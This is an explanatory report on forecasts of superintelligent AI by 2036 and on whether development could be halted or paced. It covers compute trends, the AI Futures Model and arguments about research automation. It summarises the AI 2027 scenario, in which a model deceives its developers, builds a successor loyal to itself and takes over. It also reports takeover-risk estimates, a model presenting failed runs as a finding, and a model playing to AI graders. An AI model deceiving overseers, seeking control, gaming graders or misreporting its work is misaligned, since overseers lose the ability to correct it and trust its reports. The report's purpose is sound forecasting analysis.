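# Whether Superintelligent AI Could Arrive Within a Decade, and Whether Its Development Could Be Slowed

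## What is being forecast, and what slowing it would mean

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim for it, and OpenAI's competitors are building the same kind of general-purpose systems. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time and the work on their successors. Forecasters disagree about whether frontier AI could outdo human experts at nearly all intellectual work within a decade, by the end of 2036. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether anyone could slow its development. Both disputes are needlessly hard to follow because people use the same words for different things.

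### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar milestone and the least precisely defined. Broadly, it means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, sets out eight competing definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. One is based on tests adapted from human psychology, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% on these tests and GPT-5 scored 57%. Another definition requires economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A model could come close to meeting the first definition while falling far short of the second.

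Surveys of AI researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. An older survey used the same term for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard.

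*AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts when narrower milestones will arrive. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also takes over the non-coding parts of research. These are deciding what to try, choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill AI researchers call "research taste". According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with a SAR would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

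Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Under the AI Futures Project's test, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Superintelligence is a higher level, which the group defines as a gap over the best human twice as large as the gap between the best human and the median professional. The step from SAR to TED-AI is the weakest part of this scheme, because skill at AI research need not carry over to law or medicine at any fixed rate, and the AI Futures Project describes its own conversion between the two as very rough.

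TED-AI is the milestone that best fits the question about 2036, but not everyone distinguishes it from superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses "superintelligence" for systems at the level of a SAR or a TED-AI, so his dates for superintelligence may be earlier than those of writers who use the word more strictly.

A larger source of confusion is the delay between when a system first exists and when it affects the economy. Suppose that a computer scientist and an economist both expect the first AI able to do most office work to appear in 2030. The computer scientist gives 2030 as the date of AGI. The economist wants to know when AI will show up in national productivity figures, and uses the electrification of American factories as a guide. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after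 factories first adopted electric power. On that precedent, the economist answers 2050 to 2070, even though the two agree about the technology. The lag may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Forecasts can also differ because of a question's wording, even when both versions are about feasibility. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the point at which machines could do every occupation.

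### How a frontier model improves

Companies train a model by having it process enormous amounts of data while a program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both initial training and later fine-tuning. Where a developer publishes no figure, the underlying database relies on estimates, based for instance on the hardware used and how long it ran. By this count, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

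Better methods are the other source of improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures them in two ways. One is to hold capability fixed and see how much less compute a later model needs to reach it. The other is to hold compute fixed and see how much more capable the later model is. The first measure allows forecasters to express better methods in the same unit as more hardware, and the result is effective compute:

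effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods, relative to a base year

If current methods need only a tenth of the compute that the base year's methods needed to reach the same performance, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that, over a decade, raw compute grew by seven orders of magnitude (ten million-fold) and better methods contributed more than four (ten thousand-fold). Together, these increased effective compute by at least eleven orders of magnitude, which averages nearly thirteenfold a year, with about fivefold from compute and two-and-a-half-fold from methods.

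The formula treats the two factors as independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that some improvements in method save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, some of the apparent progress in methods depends on growth in hardware. It would also mean that companies with more compute have gained the most from better methods, and that limiting hardware would slow progress more than the formula implies.

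Developers also have to find better methods, mainly by trial and error. Testing ideas uses more computation, known as experimental compute, than training the models that companies finally release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A model with a smaller final training run may therefore still use more compute overall. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. This matters for forecasts because AI that writes code and proposes experiments still needs chips to run them. It also matters for attempts to slow development,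 because a rival who learns which experiments worked can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

### Who builds frontier models

As of December 2026, five American developers build most of the frontier models: OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The seven models with the highest compute estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, according to Our World in Data. Anthropic's absence from those seven means little, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Few other companies can afford to compete. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to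 compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. The main competitors abroad are Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They have much less hardware: since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited a gap of about four months between the best Chinese and American models on the Epoch index, and thought the index arguably understated the gap.

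### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution rather than a single year. She divides 100% among the years in which the milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never will. The median is the date by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in that particular year.

The August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder show how much a median leaves out. Eli Lifland's was January 2030. He gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by June 2027, and a 90% chance only by October 2070. The early tail of his distribution is two and a half years long and the late tail is forty. Daniel Kokotajlo, working with the same model and different guesses about its inputs, had a median of November 2027 and reached 90% by April 2030. A reader who saw only the medians would put the two men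 about two years apart and miss that Lifland took seriously a possibility, decades of delay, which Kokotajlo had nearly ruled out. (Both have since moved to earlier dates.)

When a forecast has a long tail of later years, its most likely year (the mode) comes before its median. For example, a forecaster might give 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after that. Her most likely year is 2027, though she thinks there is an 82% chance that it is wrong. Her median is 2030, because that is when her running total passes 50%.

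In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Scott Alexander had suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. When the group published new medians around the end of 2025, several newspapers compared them with the old most likely year and reported a larger delay than the group had in mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out to correct that mistake.

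For the question about 2036, the relevant number is the probability a forecaster assigns to arrival before 2037. A forecaster whose median is 2045 may still put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2036 at one in three, and that figure is probably more useful than the median to a government deciding whether to prepare.

### Four things that people call slowing

A halt, or pause, stops developers from training models more capable than the best existing ones. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for a halt across the whole industry, with an international agreement to follow, and named pacing as the alternative. Pacing deliberately limits how fast frontier capabilities grow, while work continues within the limit. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know whether a forbidden training run is going on, while pacing also requires agreement on how to measure a model's capability and how much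 more capable the next one may be.

Delaying release is a much weaker step. The company trains the model but keeps it from the public, for weeks or indefinitely. This can protect outsiders from misuse, and it postpones any effect on jobs, but it does not change when the capability first exists. The company can also still use the model for AI research, so an unreleased SAR could be building its successor.

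Restricting one country's access to chips slows the developers in that country. In late November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a report by The Verge collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The United States had tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power through data centres abroad. Such a rule does not slow American developers. If they would have reached TED-AI first anyway, the restriction changes who comes second and when, but the first TED-AI still arrives at roughly the same time.

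Only a halt or pacing would directly push back the dates most forecasters give, and most of them leave both out. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their August forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, a condition the group had not always stated clearly before. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating what the technology allows. The resulting forecasts also help in deciding which kinds of slowing are worth discussing, because a treaty that takes five years to negotiate is of little use if the milestone is two years away.

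A forecaster can estimate when AI would arrive without a deliberate slowdown and still think a slowdown might occur. Suppose she puts the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2036 at 60% if nobody intervenes. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will impose a serious slowdown, which would reduce the chance of TED-AI by that date to 20%. Her forecast for what will actually happen is then 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, which is consistent with her 60% forecast for the case without intervention.

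## The case that superintelligence is a few years away

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their dates for superintelligence to 2027 or the few years after it, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They differ over the numbers but share an argument, which runs in five steps:

1. The inputs to AI development (chips, money and research labour) keep growing, so models keep improving.
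2. AI takes over the programming at AI companies (the Automated Coder, or AC).
3. AI takes over the choice of experiments as well (the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR).
4. AI research speeds up, because companies can run a great many copies of an AI researcher and each improvement helps them find the next. This is recursive self-improvement.
5. The resulting systems surpass experts in other fields too, which makes them Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and, before long, superintelligence.

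Step 1 has held since about 2010, as the growth in training compute shows. Step 4 can fail even if AI does all the research, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments still need chips. Step 5 can fail too, since skill at AI research may not carry over to other fields.

### The growth of AI's research labour

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, offers the simplest support for step 4. It compares human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, with AI research effort, which they estimate grows at least 25-fold a year. The compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many copies each year.

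Suppose that AI now supplies 1% as much research effort as all human researchers do. (That figure is only for illustration.) If AI's effort grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time until it catches up is

t = ln(100) / ln(g / 1.04)

If *g* is 25, AI effort overtakes human effort in about 1.4 years, and a year later it is about 24 times as large. If *g* is 5, overtaking takes about 2.9 years, and a year later AI effort is nearly five times as large as human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the five-fold rate in a conservative scenario, for the decade after AI matches human effort.

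The starting share matters little. If AI supplies 0.01% instead of 1%, the wait is 2.9 years at the faster rate and 5.9 at the slower. Whether the copies can do the whole job matters far more. If AI can write code but cannot choose worthwhile experiments, a thousand times as many copies will produce much more code, but the same few human researchers will still have to direct the work. The calculation applies only once AI can substitute for a researcher. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and possible well within one.

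They are more confident about what would follow. They calculate that a 600-fold rise in total research effort over ten years would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into the decade, even allowing for discoveries getting harder and researchers duplicating one another's work. Their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold rise. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because drug trials and physics experiments would not speed up to match, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

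Whether AI would keep improving without more hardware is a separate question. If the first automated researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain and the one after that still less, progress surges briefly and then fades. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance or efficiency of the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse, two of the argument's better-known advocates, cite estimates that this has generally been true in several areas of software. But they put the chance of a self-sustaining loop, the strongest version of step 4, at about 50%. Without such a loop, growth in hardware could still carry progress forward, but more slowly.

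### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* presents the same argument as a story. Lifland explained in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that plenty of people had said AI might take over, but few had worked through how it would happen. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. It has superhuman AI programmers early in 2027, superhuman AI researchers by the autumn and superintelligence around the end of the year. China steals one of the models along the way, which makes OpenBrain and the American government reluctant to slow down. Then OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is deceiving them.

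The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, the model builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control, though a small group holds most of the power. The scenario illustrates the five steps but gives no extra reason to believe them, which readers have to look for in the group's forecasting models.

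The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, has three stages. The first estimates when an automated coder (AC) will arrive. It starts from data collected by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The modellers extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the level they think an AC would need. They slow the trend for the years when they expect money, chips and staff to grow more slowly, and speed it up because AI already helps with research. They also let horizons grow faster than exponentially, because an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach.

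The weak point of this method is the threshold for an AC, since Kokotajlo could not say whether one would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore added a second method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift and extrapolate the growth of the result, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

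The second stage runs from the automated coder (AC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when every experiment still needs chips, how good AI's research taste is at the start of the stage, and how quickly that taste improves.

The third stage is takeoff, the period from the SAR to superintelligence. Here the modellers look at how long AI takes to double the amount by which it speeds up research, if nothing improves except its research taste. They call the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one *b*. If the first doubling takes a year, then *n* doublings take

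1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹ years

When *b* is 0.7, as in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take 3.2 years, and even an endless series would take less than 3.4. When *b* is 1.2, the median in the December 2025 model with Lifland's inputs, ten doublings take 26 years. In 38% of his simulations, *b* was below 1, so each doubling took less time than the last. Growing supplies of compute shorten takeoff whatever the value of *b*. After allowing for what the model left out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the AC and a 60% chance within three years.

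Changing one number by 0.5 can move the forecast for superintelligence from a few years away to a working lifetime away, and nobody has measured that number directly. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

### The November 2026 update

The project changed its forecasts less than three months after its August update, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect, because the supply of chips would still limit their work.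 In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

The group then estimated when the SAR would arrive in six ways.

| Method | Date of the SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace and automation does not speed it up further |
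| Extend the growth in labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work | Mid-2028 | Researchers report their own uplift accurately, and it keeps growing exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 | The shares keep changing as they have recently, with no extra speed from automation |
| Extend the uplift that comes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps rising in a straight line |
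| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone is enough to make progress accelerate |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is sound, and AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold |

Two of the methods give two dates each. The research taste method gives a different month depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The Epoch index gives July if we assume that AI was automating almost nothing a year ago, and December if we take researchers' own reports of uplift at face value. Those reports may be too optimistic, which would make the mid-2028 date too early as well. But Lifland and colleagues think uplift may grow faster than exponentially, and several of the methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

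The last method is the most elaborate and gives the earliest date. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for the SAR in those was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later, because the two requirements together implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the simulations kept at first.

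February 2027 is the least reliable of the dates. The simulations that produce it come from the extreme end of the group's earlier forecasts, and in the middle simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The observed result also had less than a 4% chance under the model, which is a reason to doubt the model. In its update, the group looked for where the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

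All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even the earliest forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Patel, Christiano and the heads of the labs

Progress in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to a similar view. Models struggled with school competition problems in 2024, but by autumn 2026 they were producing hundreds of important results, and OpenAI's system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years,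 or possibly months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that these systems prove things well but show little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need those abilities. Unlike mathematicians, who want new concepts, companies want to know whether a change improves their model, and they can usually measure that. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had already identified its main ingredient, attention, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. A tireless AI that knew the whole literature might constantly find such combinations.

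That supports steps 2 to 4. On step 5, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, grants that today's models are narrow, since GPT-6 can solve famous problems but cannot edit his videos. But he argues that better learning methods developed for one task carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also works for generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. If automated research packed all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, he expects the resulting models to be far more general. This is good evidence that models would improve in every field, but weaker evidence that they would outperform experts in all of them, because his examples come from fields with abundant data or easy ways to check an answer, and much professional work has neither.

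Paul Christiano once wrote a well-known argument that takeoff would be slow, but he has since changed his view. He runs the Alignment Research Center, previously headed AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year nearer 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the recent mathematics results and METR's assessment changed his mind. Christiano, who was speaking as a private citizen, also wanted companies to stop improving their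 training algorithms until their security is better, which would do little for OpenAI's commercial interests.

The heads of the leading labs had been giving early dates for longer. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. By the end of that year, according to the AI Futures Project, the earliest predictions from people at OpenAI and Anthropic were for 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's official prediction, the boldest, was for "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used that term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the safety research group Redwood Research credited the company with committing to a date but thought the prediction unlikely to come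 true. As of December 2026, that date is weeks or months away.

These executives see unreleased models, which gives them information that outsiders lack, but their predictions add little on their own. They need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing, and investors will pay more if they think superintelligence is close. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic has a particular reason to show that its progress is accelerating, because it is about to sell shares to the public. The executives' predictions also date from 2025, before the results that changed the views of Christiano and Patel.

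### How much rests on one report

Steps 2 and 3 of this argument are linked, because the methods that make a model better at coding tend to make it better at research too. The AI Futures Model assumes that the two skills improve at related rates. This link makes the whole argument more likely to hold than if all five steps were independent, in which case an 80% chance for each step would give only a 33% chance for the whole. Step 4 depends partly on other things, such as how quickly researchers run out of easy improvements and how many chips they have.

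The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he grew less comfortable with the conclusions others were drawing from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on step 5, whether a SAR would quickly become a TED-AI. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI research will be automated, but think that progress will then stall for lack of data from other fields. METR's report therefore couldn't settle a disagreement between two forecasters who both give a 70% chance that the SAR arrives in 2027 but differ on whether TED-AI follows by the end of that year. If one puts the chance of that step at 60%, the overall chance is 42%, which is inside the AI Futures Project's range. If the other puts it at 25%,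 the overall chance is 18%.

The new forecasts are also less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report their biggest single source, and Christiano and Patel also cite it. The report covers one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Tadepalli thinks that extra experimental compute probably explains part of the acceleration. If he is right, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7-fold, and the method that depends on that figure would give a later date.

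The forecasters also move in the same social circles. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive AI scene in San Francisco amplifies any alarm about AI, and recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the companies' own statements had justified most of the change months earlier, and that forecasters should have believed them without waiting for METR. But he also thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

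The mathematics results are separate evidence, since anyone can check a proof. They show that AI can solve very hard problems when the question is precise, but not that it can choose a good research question, which step 3 requires.

The case for superintelligence by 2036 depends much less on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland's median for the AC was already January 2030 in August, before METR's report existed. Older methods that do not use the assessment also give dates within the decade, and the AI Futures Project described two of them in December 2025. One extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This method is crude because every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off, and by November 2026 Patel was asking Christiano why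 AI revenue growth was slowing. The other method uses the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI, and then when developers will have that much. An older model of this kind by Davidson gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with recent data, and one from Epoch AI gives 2034.

If METR's estimate turned out to be badly wrong, the case for 2027 would lose most of its support, while the case for some time before 2037 would be about as strong as it was in August. Some forecasters found the latter unconvincing even then. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

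## The case that it will take much longer

People who expect superintelligence soon usually hold three beliefs, which the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. They think that AI will soon automate and speed up AI research, that far more capable systems will quickly follow, and that those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Sceptics often accept one of these beliefs and reject the next.

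Those who expect later dates have three main arguments. AI's skill at mathematics and programming may not carry over to work that is hard to check. The chips, electricity and money may run out. And people may be slow to adopt what the companies build. Either of the first two problems could delay TED-AI itself, whereas slow adoption would mostly delay its effects.

### Work that nobody can easily check

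Many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming come from reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful attempts. Proof checkers and software tests can do this checking quickly and cheaply. No comparable check exists for a legal strategy or a research plan. It may take years to see whether one worked, and people may still disagree afterwards. Developers can pay human judges, who are slow and often disagree, or they can use another model as the judge, but the model in training may learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at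 producing what an AI grader will like.

In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers would improve them at everything else. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains that they had some reason to, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. But the reasoning models of 2025 became much better at mathematics, logic and code without becoming able to book a flight or organise an event. When Anthropic's models later improved at acting on their own, 80,000 Hours credited training them directly on such tasks. If that is right, each new field may need its own practice problems and way of marking them.

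An AI model can be stronger in one field than in another even when both have checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the equivalent index for software engineering.

The carry-over problem matters most at the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to TED-AI, which Tadepalli considers the real point of dispute. An SAR would start with no more data about medicine or law than its developers had, and it might not be able to gather more of it quickly. He finds this bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to join the debate. The best evidence comes from tests of how well models handle work that needs judgement.

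*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals in AI safety, a field in which many questions have no measurable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, they agreed with researchers from outside their discussion 68% of the time, counting only judgements that the rater held with strong confidence.

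For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other models' results could be explained by chance.

Some of this failure looks fixable. Fable 5 scored 48% with brief thinking and 60% at maximum effort. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it picked the researchers' favourite in only about a quarter of the other 18. In those 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, so the errors look more like a bias than an inability to judge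 research.

The test is also a limited measure of judgement. A reader's comment on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and could not search the web. With so few pairs, any model's score could be about ten points too high or too low. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so the test measures agreement with people's opinions.

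*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different standard, the research that people went on to publish. It had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the ones whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that humans had missed. Both tests concern research, so they are also a reason to doubt that the SAR itself is close.

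Tests of ordinary office work give similar results. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The output for every task would still have needed revision or rejection. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models tested met the standard either.

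The scores are rising, though. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 matched the professional on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain came from better software around the models. AI still fails most of these projects, but a sixfold improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only on tasks that can be checked automatically.

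The main reply to the carry-over argument is that a superhuman researcher could solve the problem itself. Mowshowitz argues that whoever has a SAR can use it to build better AI, and so quickly ends up with a TED-AI. The example of human experts makes this more plausible. A trainee lawyer becomes a good lawyer after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model reads, so data is short partly because models learn inefficiently, and a SAR would look for better ways of learning.

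An AI that devised new training methods would still have to test them. To find out whether a method produces good legal judgement, somebody has to recognise it, and the TASTE results suggest that models may be poor at this. Some knowledge also takes time to gather, and reasoning cannot replace the last four years of a five-year medical trial.

But if a SAR arrives in 2028, these obstacles would have to last about eight years to keep TED-AI from arriving by the end of 2036. It seems possible that they would last that long in a few fields, but less likely that they would in nearly all fields. The carry-over problem is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of it by 2036.

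### Chips, power and money

Spending on AI compute cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and Josh You found that the company's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it would be spending about $10 trillion a year by late 2030, roughly a third of what the American economy now produces annually. Training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year. If that continued, the largest training run would grow from about 10²⁷ FLOP today to more than 3 × 10²⁹ in four years. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, so compute can grow faster than spending, but not by enough to make up for a sharp slowdown in spending.

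80,000 Hours expects the limits to become serious between 2028 and 2032. Until then, AI companies can expand by taking chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. If current growth continued, AI would account for a huge fraction of all three by 2032. The time left depends on AI's present share of an input, *s*, the yearly growth in AI's use of it, *g*, and the yearly growth in total supply, *h*:

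t = ln(1/s) / ln(g/h)

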